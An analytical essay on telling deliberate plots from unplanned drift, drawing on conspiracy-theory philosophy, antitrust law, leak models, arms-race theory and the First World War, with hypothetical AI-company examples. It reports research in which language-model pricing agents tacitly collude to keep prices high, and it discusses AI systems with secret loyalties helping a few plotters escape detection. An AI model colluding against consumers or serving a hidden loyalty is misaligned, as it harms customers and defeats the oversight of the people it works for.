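Knowing who benefits from an outcome rarely helps much in deciding whether someone planned it, although people who suspect a plan usually begin there. When George II became king of Great Britain in 1727, Parliament had to set his Civil List, the yearly sum that paid for his household. Everyone expected him to dismiss the chief minister, Sir Robert Walpole, whom he had called a great rogue, and to appoint Sir Spencer Compton. But the king put off announcing a decision. Rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by offering him more and more public money. He received far more than any king before him, and Walpole then kept his job.

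Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, sets out three explanations for a king's profitable delay. Somebody close to the king, probably Queen Caroline, may have planned the delay to start the bidding. The king may have been undecided at first, until somebody saw that his indecision was profitable and advised him to prolong it. Or he may just have been slow and lucky. He gets the same money in all three cases, so we can't tell from his gain which explanation is true.

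In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper criticised what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that we explain a social event by finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. Popper accepted that people conspire, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he thought that few conspiracies ultimately succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. He wanted social science to explain the consequences that nobody foresaw.

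In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, Nozick (1994) names two rival kinds of explanation. An invisible-hand explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed came from people who had no such pattern in mind. A hidden-hand explanation traces apparently accidental or unrelated events to somebody's design. An invisible hand can work through a filter, which removes whatever does not fit the pattern, or through an equilibrium, in which everyone adjusts to those around them until a pattern forms. Competition among AI labs can work in both ways, since it eliminates some firms and leads others to adapt.

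An arrangement may need one kind of explanation for its origin and the other for its survival. Nozick imagines a society without a ruling class, where rich parents send their children to the same schools and holiday resorts. The children marry each other, hire people with similar backgrounds and sit on each other's boards. They set up organisations to think about public questions and talk to officials. The result may be a ruling class that nobody set out to create, "even if later it consciously maintains itself".

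Jackson (2002), in *Functional Explanation in Economics*, makes a similar point about institutions that have useful effects. People may create an institution for its effect, notice the effect later and keep the institution because of it, or never notice the effect at all. These possibilities roughly match the three explanations of the king's windfall. They also apply to an AI company that a government has come to depend on. The company may have sought that dependence from the start, or it may have discovered the value of being depended on years after officials chose its product for convenience.

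Elster (1979) makes a more specific objection to "who benefits?" in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Many Marxist writers assumed that every institution in capitalist society exists because it serves capitalism. When the state did something that hurt capitalists, these writers said it was protecting capitalists' long-term interests. Because they could appeal to either short-term or long-term interests, they could make any policy fit their assumption.

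Elster also found this reasoning inconsistent. If an institution survives only because it benefits a group, without anyone planning it, then one that hurts the group now should disappear before any later benefit arrives. Only someone who looks ahead can accept a loss now for a later gain, so anyone who appeals to long-term interests is assuming a planner and needs evidence that the planner exists.

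Critics of an AI company can fall into the same habit. If the company opposes a safety law, they say it is protecting its profits, and if it supports the law, they say it is protecting its future profits by burdening smaller rivals. Either accusation may be true. But if the critics would have found a benefit whatever the company did, finding one is not evidence of a deliberate plan.

### Plots do happen

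Popper's argument has encouraged some people to dismiss any accusation of a plot, which Pigden thinks is a mistake. He defines a conspiracy as a secret plan by a group to influence events partly by covert action, and points out that history is full of them. Popper was right that conspiracies don't explain everything, but hardly anybody thinks they do.

Plots can shape events even if most of them eventually fail. A long plot can succeed at many steps before it goes wrong, and some plots succeed completely. "You cannot have a coup without a conspiracy, and some coups succeed," Pigden writes. In 1688 a group of English noblemen invited William of Orange to invade, leading officers of King James II deserted him by prior arrangement, and the political order that followed lasted for centuries. The Communist hardliners who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 failed, and they hastened the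 collapse of the Soviet state they were trying to save. So an outcome that nobody wanted may still have come from a plot.

Assuming drift by default can lead to serious mistakes. Pigden cites the historian Robert Conquest on the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33. Conquest concluded that Stalin had deliberately starved the peasants by seizing their grain, though he conceded that it was reasonable to presume that bad harvests had caused the famine and clumsy policy had made it worse, as in many other famines.

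Pigden argues that simplicity depends on who is involved, in reply to people who say we should prefer simpler explanations to plots. In the 1950s and 1960s the FBI ran a programme to harass people it considered subversive. A man married to a civil rights worker might have received an anonymous letter accusing his wife of an affair. The simplest explanation was a malicious acquaintance, but in some cases the FBI had written the letter. Once we know that an organisation does such things, a plot by that organisation is no longer a far-fetched explanation.

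Officials can also exploit the bad reputation of conspiracy theories. During the *Spycatcher* trial in Australia, a lawyer suggested to Britain's Cabinet Secretary that the government had agreed to let a friendly writer reveal an embarrassing spy story. The Cabinet Secretary called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and denied it. Pigden thinks there probably was such an agreement. In a later paper, *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, he argues that a policy of never believing conspiracy theories would be a political disaster. In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith likewise wants us to judge each accusation on its merits.

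According to *Pigden Revisited* (2022), Popper was not criticising belief in conspiracy theories as most people now understand them, so Pigden misread him. This is mainly a dispute about Popper, because Pigden also says that Popper's official thesis leaves room for many real conspiracies. The harder problem for an analyst is that knowing how common plots are is not enough to work out how often a suspicious pattern comes from one. Even if plots are common, innocent patterns that look like them may be more common.

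### Would somebody else have done the same?

Suppose an AI company, Tarn, contracts for 60 per cent of the advanced chips that factories will make next year, and smaller developers can't buy enough to train their next models. Tarn may have wanted the chips for its own work and accepted the shortage as a foreseen side effect, or it may have had a deliberate agenda to shut out the smaller developers.

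The political scientist Fred Greenstein separated two questions that people often confuse when they ask whether a leader made a difference. The first is whether the action was dispensable, meaning that the outcome would have happened without it. The second is whether the actor was dispensable, meaning that anyone else in that position would have done the same. The substitution test addresses the second question. To answer the first, we have to remove the action, either in reality or in imagination.

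The answers can differ. If only one factory in the world can make the chips, its decision to sell to Tarn was necessary, but perhaps anyone running that factory would have sold to the highest bidder. Tarn's chief executive may be a fanatic unlike any other executive in the industry, but if two rivals were ready to buy the same chips, the smaller developers would have gone without them anyway.

To apply the substitution test to Tarn, an analyst could look at rivals with similar finances and demand forecasts. If they tried to buy just as many chips, Tarn's purchase looks like a response to competition. If they all thought Tarn's order was absurdly large, the analyst has more reason to examine the chief executive's own aims.

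The result depends on what the substitute wants, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The test can also miss a deliberate agenda. If boards only appoint people who crave control, every plausible successor would buy the chips to shut others out. Rivals may also behave alike because they agreed to.

Removing an actor shows how much an outcome depends on that actor. If Tarn closed and another large company took over its contracts, the smaller developers would be no better off, as we should expect of the processes that Critch calls robust and agent-agnostic. But a plan can also survive the loss of a planner, as when a junta replaces a dead general. And an outcome can depend on an actor that didn't plan it. For example, closing the only chip factory would end Tarn's advantage over smaller developers, because nobody would get any chips.

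Researchers can't usually remove powerful people to see what happens, but some leaders die in office. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) used such deaths as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that works much as an experiment would, to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. Simply comparing growth under different leaders can't settle this, because growth also affects who is in charge. The paper cites evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. The timing of a heart attack or a riding accident, by contrast, probably has little to do with the economy.

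Kellogg Insight's article *Do Leaders Matter?* describes Jones and Olken's research on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Sixty-five of the leaders died in office of natural causes and 12 died in accidents. Jones and Olken compared growth before and after these 77 deaths and found robust evidence that leaders matter. The effects were strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. Leaders also appeared to affect policy, especially monetary policy.

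A death in office removes one leader and puts another in the same position, so it bears on both of Greenstein's questions. Growth did change after such deaths, so at least some leaders were not interchangeable, and what they did had consequences. If growth had never changed, we would not know whether successors had acted as their predecessors did or had acted differently without affecting growth.

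The sample is small, particularly for democracies, where only 22 deaths were available, so the study may have missed a real effect there. It also measured growth, which leaders can raise or ruin unintentionally, so it doesn't show what they planned. Still, it is evidence against the idea that circumstances always determine what people in power do. The result for autocracies suggests that an AI company founder whom no board can overrule has more room to pursue personal aims than a chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss. This extrapolates from countries to companies, however, and competition may restrain a founder even when the board can't.

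### What an actor does, hides and writes down

When incentives change, people with different aims may start to behave differently. Suppose chip factories double their output, so Tarn can get all the chips it needs without depriving anyone. If Tarn cancels its surplus orders, it probably just wanted chips. If it buys the extra output too, it becomes more likely that Tarn wants to keep others out. That becomes more likely still if a regulator forbids the purchases and Tarn then lobbies for a licence that only it can obtain, because Tarn would be pursuing the same result by other means.

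This test can mislead in both directions. A company may keep buying out of habit or because of long contracts, even after its original reasons no longer apply. Planners also respond to incentives, so a fine may stop a deliberate plan as easily as it stops a competitive race. A patient planner may behave well for a year to avoid attention, the kind of step backwards that Elster thought only intentional actors could take.

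Elster's argument also suggests looking for actions that cost the actor money. For example, Tarn might leave 100,000 of its chips in storage when other developers would pay $2 an hour to rent each one, giving up $200,000 an hour, or about $1.75 billion a year. A company that only wanted to make money from its chips would rent them out, while one that wanted to keep chips from its rivals would not. Competition lawyers treat conduct against a firm's own interest as a plus factor, and arms race researchers look for costly signals of a government's intentions.

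A sacrifice shows at most that the actor wants something besides immediate profit. Tarn may expect to earn more later by training a model on those chips, it may be waiting for a power station to connect its new data centre, or it may have made a mistake. A company may also give up money for the public good, for example by delaying a dangerous model. To avoid the trick with time scales that Elster criticised, an analyst should decide in advance how long Tarn has to recover its losses. Otherwise the analyst could explain any loss as an investment and attribute it, like any profit, to greed.

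Concealment suggests that an actor expected somebody to object. If Tarn bought its chips through a string of companies with no visible link to it, it might have been hiding a plan to dominate the market, or it might have feared that sellers would raise their prices once they knew who was buying. Companies keep many secrets for ordinary reasons, so it matters whom they deceive. Hiding a purchase from sellers is common in business, but hiding it from Tarn's own directors is harder to explain, because they would benefit from a lower price. Even so, concealment doesn't prove that harm was intended, since a company may hide a side effect that it regrets but is unwilling to stop. Planners may also work in public through lawful steps, so a lack of concealment doesn't rule out a plan.

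Planning records are the most direct evidence of what people were trying to do. If a memo's author writes that smaller developers "will run short", that shows only that the author foresaw the shortage. If the author rejects a cheaper contract because it would leave chips on the market, the author was aiming at the shortage. Investigators also need to know when the author wrote the memo, who chose to release it, and whether anyone acted on it, since companies draw up plans that they never carry out and ambitious employees exaggerate.

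A real plan may not explain the outcome either. Nozick notes that everybody might aim at a pattern and still produce it in a way none of them imagined, as a side effect of their plans. Tarn's directors might decide to bankrupt a rival, which then goes out of business because its own model fails. The directors would have had a deliberate agenda, but it would not have caused the rival's collapse.

Records helped in the case of George II. George I died in Germany on 11 June 1727, and the news reached England on the 14th. The papers of the Duke of Newcastle, an ally of Walpole, show that Walpole was discussing the Civil List with the new king on the 15th, while he was still supposedly in disgrace. Pigden concludes that there probably was a plot to raise the king's income and that Walpole was behind it. Nobody has produced a note in which Walpole advises the king to keep quiet about his decision,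 so luck remains possible.

### How much should each finding count?

Analysts can use odds to combine such findings. An analyst who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Tarn planned to shut out smaller developers gives odds of 1 to 9 for a plan over drift. For each new finding, the analyst estimates how many times as likely it would be with a plan as without one. This is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds by it gives the new odds. The numbers below are invented.

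Tarn would benefit from a shortage whether or not it had planned one, so its benefit has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds of a plan at 1 to 9. The idle chips are better evidence. If half of companies with such a plan would leave chips idle, and a tenth of other companies would, the ratio is 5. The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 5 in 14, or about 36 per cent. Investigators then find an internal document that discusses keeping chips from competitors. They would expect to find such a document in 30 per cent of companies with a plan and 3 per cent of those without, a ratio of 10. The odds rise to 50 to 9, or about 85 per cent.

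This multiplication assumes that idle chips make such a document neither more nor less likely, both among companies with a plan and among companies without one. That may be false, because an aggressive purchasing manager might both order too many chips and write boastful memos at a company with no plan. If 20 per cent of companies with idle chips but no plan also had such a document, the ratio for the document would be 30 to 20, or 1.5, instead of 10. The odds of a plan would then be 7.5 to 9, a probability of about 45 per cent.

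The starting odds also matter. With the same evidence and the original ratios, an analyst who began at 1 to 99 would end at about 34 per cent, while one who began at even odds would end at 98 per cent. Dentith (2016) disputes the common assumption that conspiracy explanations start out less likely than their rivals, and argues that this depends on what we count as a conspiracy. An analyst should therefore say where the starting odds come from. A company's record is relevant, as the FBI example shows, and so is the number of other companies that bought chips in bulk for ordinary reasons.

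Failing to find something can also be informative. Political scientists who reconstruct, step by step, how an event came about call their method process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out the method, which uses four tests that Stephen Van Evera described in 1997. A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, though passing does little to confirm it. A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does little to weaken it. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others. BetterEvaluation warns that such evidence is rarely available.

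The table applies the tests to Tarn, again with invented numbers and a starting probability of 10 per cent. The last column assumes that investigators searched properly.

| Test | Example | Chance of finding it if there was a plan | Chance if there was none | Probability of a plan if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The chief executive often talks about crushing competitors | 60% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
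| Hoop | Somebody in charge knew that smaller developers would run short | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| Smoking gun | A memo rejects a cheaper contract because it would leave chips for others | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |
| Doubly decisive | Complete and reliable minutes give shutting out others as the reason for the purchase | 99% | 1% | 92% | 0.1% |

The hoop test works because nobody can aim at an outcome they never thought of. Establishing that Tarn's leaders had no idea of the shortage would nearly rule out the accusation, but showing that they knew barely strengthens it. Finding the missing memo would strongly support the accusation, but its absence is only weak evidence in Tarn's defense because most planners never write down anything so incriminating.

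Evidence doesn't always fit these categories, because investigators may be unsure whether the memo is genuine or whether somebody removed pages from the minutes. As these doubts grow, a smoking gun or a hoop test becomes no stronger than a straw in the wind.

### Would somebody have talked?

People often reject an alleged plot because nobody involved has revealed it. This is a kind of hoop test, in which a real plot should have leaked by now. The physicist David Grimes built a model to estimate how long a secret can last. The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* explains that the estimate depends on how likely a participant is to disclose the secret, on purpose or by accident, how many people know it, and how that number changes over time.

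*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) applied its model to claims that the moon landings were fake, that climate change is a hoax, that vaccines are dangerous and that vested interests are suppressing a cure for cancer. The model predicted that each alleged plot would soon have come to light, even if the participants were very good at keeping secrets. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. The supposed moon-landing plot would have been far larger, with an estimated 411,000 participants, according to Grist's *Most conspiracy theories have one giant problem*.

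Critics objected to both Grimes's mathematics and his data. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* accepts that larger and longer plots are more likely to be exposed, but endorses another writer's claim that Grimes made a basic mathematical error. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments*, a reader pointed out that Grimes estimated the leak rate from only three cases. Two gave a rate of around 0.000005, while the third gave about 0.00025, some 50 times higher.

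Adding time to the calculation for the 300-person coup plot shows how much this matters. If each of *N* people has a yearly chance *p* of revealing the secret, it survives *t* years with probability (1 − *p*) raised to the power *Nt*. Over ten years, the two rates give these results:

| People who know | Chance of secrecy at the lower rate | Chance of secrecy at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |
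| 1,000 | 95% | 8% |
| 411,000 | practically zero | practically zero |

411,000 people could not realistically keep a secret at either rate. A thousand people would probably keep one for a decade at the lower rate but would almost certainly fail at the higher one, so Grimes's conclusion about plots of that size is much less secure than his conclusion about the moon landings.

The three cases also came from plots that somebody had exposed. Such a sample leaves out plots that never came out, which probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. And a plot doesn't have to stay secret for ever, because a group that has taken over a government may not care who finds out.

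AI could make the absence of leaks much weaker evidence against a plot, because it could let a few people do what once took thousands. An analyst might start by giving a 10 per cent probability to a plot that would need 1,000 helpers. At the higher leak rate, ten years without a leak should lower that to about 1 per cent. If AI systems do the helpers' work and only ten people have to know, the same ten years should lower it only to about 9.8 per cent.

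One of Pigden's conditions for a conspiracy is confidence that partners will keep quiet, and a plotter can choose ten people far more carefully than a thousand. An AI system with a secret loyalty would have no friends to confide in and no career to protect by going to the police. A single person with enough loyal AI could have a deliberate agenda without conspiring in Pigden's sense, which requires a group.

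A plotter who relied on AI systems could still be exposed. A system that did not share the plotter's aims might report the plot, and investigators who got hold of a system could question many copies of it, which they can't do with a human suspect. Training an AI system also leaves traces, such as data, instructions, access logs and electricity bills. But investigators may need the plotter's permission, or a court order, to see the logs, whereas a former employee can talk to a journalist without the company's permission. If the plotter controls the logs, even a thorough search may find nothing.

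## How do competition law and the study of arms races infer intent?

Companies that fix prices try to hide the evidence. Leslie (2025), in *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox*, lists methods such as code names, encrypted email, sham trade associations that give rivals an excuse to meet, and forged documents that make the companies look innocent. Studies that Leslie cites estimate that authorities investigate or prosecute only about a tenth of price-fixing conspiracies. American courts have therefore spent decades working out what they may infer from behaviour alone. Scholars of arms races face a similar problem, because the governments involved all say they are arming in self-defence.

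### Why rivals may raise prices together

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between rivals that restrain trade. It does not ban high prices, which rivals can sometimes reach without an agreement.

Suppose two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make, and reset their prices every round. The table uses a standard formula for how customers respond to prices.

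| | Price of firm A | Price of firm B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both compete** | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| **Both charge what a monopolist would** | 1.93 | 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| **A undercuts B** | 1.66 | 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

If both prices are high, A can gain about 7 by undercutting B for one round. But if B retaliates and prices fall to the competitive level, A loses about 11 in every round until prices recover. If A expects quick retaliation, it will keep its price high without speaking to B, which lawyers call conscious parallelism.

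In *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a suburban cinema accused the big film distributors of conspiring to keep new releases from it. All of them had refused its requests, for much the same reasons. The cinema was six miles from the centre of Baltimore and had less than a tenth of a downtown cinema's catchment area, so each distributor could have refused in its own interest. A court had already found that the same distributors conspired over film releases, but the Supreme Court gave that finding little weight because it did not concern Baltimore or the same years. The Court held that similar behaviour did not settle whether the refusals came "from independent decision or from an agreement", and it upheld the jury's verdict for the distributors.

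Economic motive was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp* (1986). Two American television makers accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of conspiring to sell at a loss in America for about 20 years to drive them out of business. The Court required evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the companies had acted independently. It also thought the alleged plan made little economic sense, because the losses were certain and the rewards distant. At 5 per cent interest, a firm that loses $100 million a year for 20 years would need about $265 million a year in extra profit over the next 20 years to break even. Each conspirator would also be tempted to let the others bear the losses. A mistaken verdict would also discourage the price cuts that competition law is supposed to encourage.

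The Court's reasoning is weakest where it treats the plan's lack of success as strong evidence that no plan existed. The American companies RCA and Zenith still had the largest market shares, but the accused companies' combined share had risen from a fifth or less to nearly half. A slow plan would explain that rise about as well as good, cheap televisions would. People also attempt plans that fail, as the Soviet hardliners did in their 1991 coup, and someone who wants power more than money may accept losses that an investor would not.

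The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) set a test that accusers must pass before they can demand a company's documents. Telephone customers had sued four regional companies that together controlled at least 90 per cent of local service. All four had obstructed new competitors, and none had seriously tried to enter another's territory. The Court found that each company had its own reason to resist newcomers. As former monopolists, they might also have stayed out of each other's territory because each expected the others to do the same. Parallel conduct was therefore not enough, and the customers needed facts that plausibly suggested an agreement. They had quoted one chief executive as saying that invading a neighbour's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court observed that this was only part of what he had reportedly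 said.

Parallel pricing can hurt customers as much as a monopoly does, but it is lawful. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave two reasons for this in *Valspar Corporation v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Company* (2017). Some courts and scholars don't consider parallel pricing an "agreement" in the legal sense, and there is no workable remedy, because a judge can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors will react.

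### How courts weigh plus factors

Since parallel conduct is not enough, accusers look for plus factors. Courts have recognised dozens of them, and no court has drawn up a complete list. The main ones are these:

| Plus factor | Why it suggests an agreement | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few sellers, high barriers to entry and near-identical products | Sellers can organise, enforce and hide a cartel more easily | The same conditions help firms follow each other without an agreement |
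| A motive to conspire | The firms would gain from higher prices | Almost any group of sellers would |
| Conduct against a firm's own interest | A firm might raise its price in a weak market only if its rivals had promised to follow | It may have predicted that they would follow |
| A complex, unprecedented change that rivals make at the same moment | They are unlikely to have thought of it separately | They may all be reacting to the same event |
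| Signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as secret meetings or exchanged promises | The firms probably discussed a common plan | Rivals also meet for lawful reasons |

*Valspar* shows that courts can weigh substantially the same evidence of conspiracy differently. Valspar bought the white pigment titanium dioxide from DuPont. Over 12 years, the pigment's main suppliers announced parallel price rises 31 times, and Valspar claimed that a conspiracy had cost it $176 million. In an earlier case, a Maryland court had thought the evidence strong enough for a trial, and the remaining suppliers settled. A Delaware court considered substantially the same evidence and ruled for DuPont without a trial. The Third Circuit agreed with the Delaware court, with one judge dissenting. It reasoned that in a market with only a few sellers, evidence of a motive to conspire or of conduct against self-interest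 mostly shows that each firm watches the others, so Valspar needed evidence of a traditional conspiracy.

Leslie thinks this reasoning makes the most likely conspiracies the hardest to prove. Price-fixing is easiest when there are few sellers, but judges discount the evidence in those markets, reasoning that the firms don't need to conspire. Leslie replies that they often do need to. Firms that talk can negotiate a price, punish cheating and clear up misunderstandings, all of which are difficult if they can only watch each other.

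Both sides have a point, as an invented example shows. Suppose cartels exist in 2 per cent of industries with many sellers and 20 per cent of industries with few. Prices rise in parallel in 90 per cent of industries with a cartel. Without a cartel, they do so in 5 per cent of industries with many sellers and 60 per cent of those with few. After a parallel rise, the chance of a cartel is then about 27 per cent in both kinds of industry. Having few sellers makes a cartel more likely before anyone looks at prices, but it also makes parallel prices weaker evidence of one. A judge who considers only the second effect will acquit too many cartels in industries with few sellers.

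Judges can also go wrong by examining clues one at a time. The Supreme Court has told them to look at the evidence as a whole, but Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, finds that judges increasingly dismiss each item because it would not prove a conspiracy alone. Weak clues can add up to a strong case unless they share an innocent cause. The Third Circuit thought that some of Valspar's clues did, because they resulted from the market having few sellers.

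*Valspar* and Leslie's articles leave open how much each factor should count. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* proposes ranking the factors by how strongly they indicate explicit collusion, and calls the strongest "super plus factors". This emphasizes conduct that firms would rarely choose when acting alone.

### When software keeps prices high

Programs that set prices make the problem harder because they can keep prices high without anyone planning it. Emilio Calvano and three other economists demonstrated this in 2020 using Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. It tries prices at random, updates the scores according to the profits that follow, and gradually settles on the prices that score best. Two such programs, competing in a market like the one in the pricing example, learned to charge well above the competitive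 price. Although nobody had programmed them to retaliate, when one cut its price, the other cut too, and both prices rose again over several rounds.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a competitor could easily have exploited them, so the danger to real customers seemed limited. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models, which are already trained, would do the same. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. In each round, each copy saw up to 100 earlier rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It was not told how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer, and the copies could communicate only through their prices.

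Both copies had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions repeated that they should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds and averaged the last 50 rounds. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions. They were higher with the version that stressed profit, and the copies given it earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. The main findings held when Fish and colleagues repeated the work with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

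To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched 88,419 sentences from the models' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers also rewound the simulation to earlier rounds, erased the model's notes and replaced its plan with a warning about price wars. Across 3,024 such trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Replacing the plan with one to undercut the competitor lowered the price by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain both results, so the plan's content made a difference. The effects are small compared with a monopolist's markup of about 0.93, so fear of price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

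The experiment used simple markets, while real ones have more firms, changing costs and customers who haggle. Still, it shows that high prices can result from instructions that an honest shopkeeper might write. The high prices are an unforeseen result if she has no idea this can happen, and a foreseen side effect if she has read the research and uses the software anyway. Asking the software would not help her much, because when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not lead a seller into collusion. An investigator would not find a secret meeting either. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

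Later research extends the concern beyond prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up markets without communicating. It also cites a 2026 study in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, harming consumers without any agreement.

Software can also carry out a real agreement. In late 2022 and early 2023, American renters sued the software company RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that RealPage's software enabled landlords to collude on rents. A federal court approved settlements in October 2026, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The fund totals $359,925,000, and the settling companies also agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement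 website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. In a separate case, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The property manager Willow Bridge later settled in the same case, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

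The renters' settlements don't establish whether the landlords conspired. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. The size of the payment isn't strong evidence of guilt either. In *Twombly*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that the cost of producing documents pushes companies to settle even weak cases. Courts also triple the damages for price-fixing, so if the damages were $5 billion before tripling, a 2.4 per cent chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $360 million.

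### Arming from fear and arming from ambition

Governments that worry about a rival's weapons usually have no court to turn to. Suppose country A buys tanks because it fears country B. B can't be sure the tanks are for defence, so it buys some too, and A ends up facing more tanks than before. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis compared two explanations of such rivalries. In the spiral model, both countries mainly want to be safe, and each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. In the deterrence model, one country wants to expand and will do so if others look weak. The models imply opposite policies, because reassurance can calm a frightened country but may encourage an ambitious one, while firmness can restrain an ambitious country but leads a frightened one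 to buy more weapons. The outbreak of the First World War is the usual example of a spiral, and the failed attempt to appease Hitler at Munich in 1938 is usually cited as a warning against concessions.

A rival's reaction may not reveal which model is right. If A builds more tanks and B responds in kind, A's generals can say that B was always aggressive, while A's diplomats can say that A has frightened B. Jervis also thought that governments tend to assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious, and so see no innocent reason for a rival to arm.

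Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, considered much the same question in a memorandum of January 1907. He thought Germany was either deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and the seas or expanding without a clear plan. He argued that Britain did not need to decide which was true, because a Germany that became dominant by drift would be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable argument about how much danger Britain faced, but on Jervis's account, the choice between reassurance and firmness still depended on what Germany wanted.

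A country's choice of weapons is sometimes evidence of its intent. Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and the two need different equipment. A country that builds fortresses along its border can protect itself without threatening anyone. If the same weapons serve both purposes, a peaceful country has to show its intent some other way.

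Andrew Kydd worked out one way to infer a country's intent in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A costly signal is a gesture that a trustworthy country is willing to make but an aggressive one would be reluctant to make. Suppose that gaining a rival's trust is worth 6 to either kind of country. A peaceful country loses 1 by scrapping 1,000 tanks, but a country planning an invasion loses 4 because it needs the tanks. Both would scrap 1,000 to gain trust, so the gesture wouldn't distinguish them. At 3,000 tanks the losses are 3 and 12, and only the peaceful country would do it. At 7,000 neither would. In this example the signal works only between 1,500 and 6,000 tanks.

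Kydd's main historical example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government planning to invade Western Europe would not have wanted to lose those tanks. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, and a government that can no longer pay for its army may shrink it whatever its aims. The cuts were good evidence that an attack had become less likely, but weaker evidence about what Soviet leaders would have done with more money.

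### Who planned the First World War?

Historians still disagree about whether Germany planned the First World War, even though they have had more than a century to study the decisions of 1914 and can read diaries, telegrams and minutes that investigators of a current government rarely see.

The German historian Fritz Fischer made the best-known case that Germany's part in starting the First World War was deliberate. *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, published in German in 1961, drew on government files to argue that German leaders sought to become a world power and knowingly risked a European war in July 1914. An important document was the September Programme, a list of war aims from 9 September 1914 that included annexations and economic control of central Europe. In a second book, in 1969, Fischer went further, arguing that Germany's leaders had been preparing for war since a meeting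 on 8 December 1912. There, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for a delay of 18 months, which would have ended in June 1914, the month an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne.

This evidence is less conclusive than the dates suggest. The chancellor was not at the meeting, and an admiral who was there wrote in his diary that the result amounted to almost nothing. Critics also point out that Germany did not then prepare its economy for a long war. The September Programme dates from about five weeks after the fighting began, so it is good evidence of what German leaders wanted once they were at war, but much weaker evidence of why they had gone to war.

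In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spread responsibility much more widely. Serbian intelligence officers had helped the assassins, Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, France encouraged Russia to stand firm, and Russia ordered general mobilisation before Germany did. Each government took risks expecting others to back down, and few leaders understood how their decisions would combine. Clark considered the war a tragedy rather than a crime. Other historians, including John Röhl, replied that this account plays down the documentary evidence about Berlin, where the Kaiser and his chancellor had promised Austria-Hungary their support in early July.

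People disagree partly because they mean different wars. German leaders encouraged an Austrian war against Serbia, so that war was one of their aims. Many historians think they accepted a serious risk of war with Russia and France without making it their goal, which would make the larger war a foreseen side effect. Fischer later argued that they wanted the larger war too. The same telegram urging Austria-Hungary to act quickly fits both accounts.

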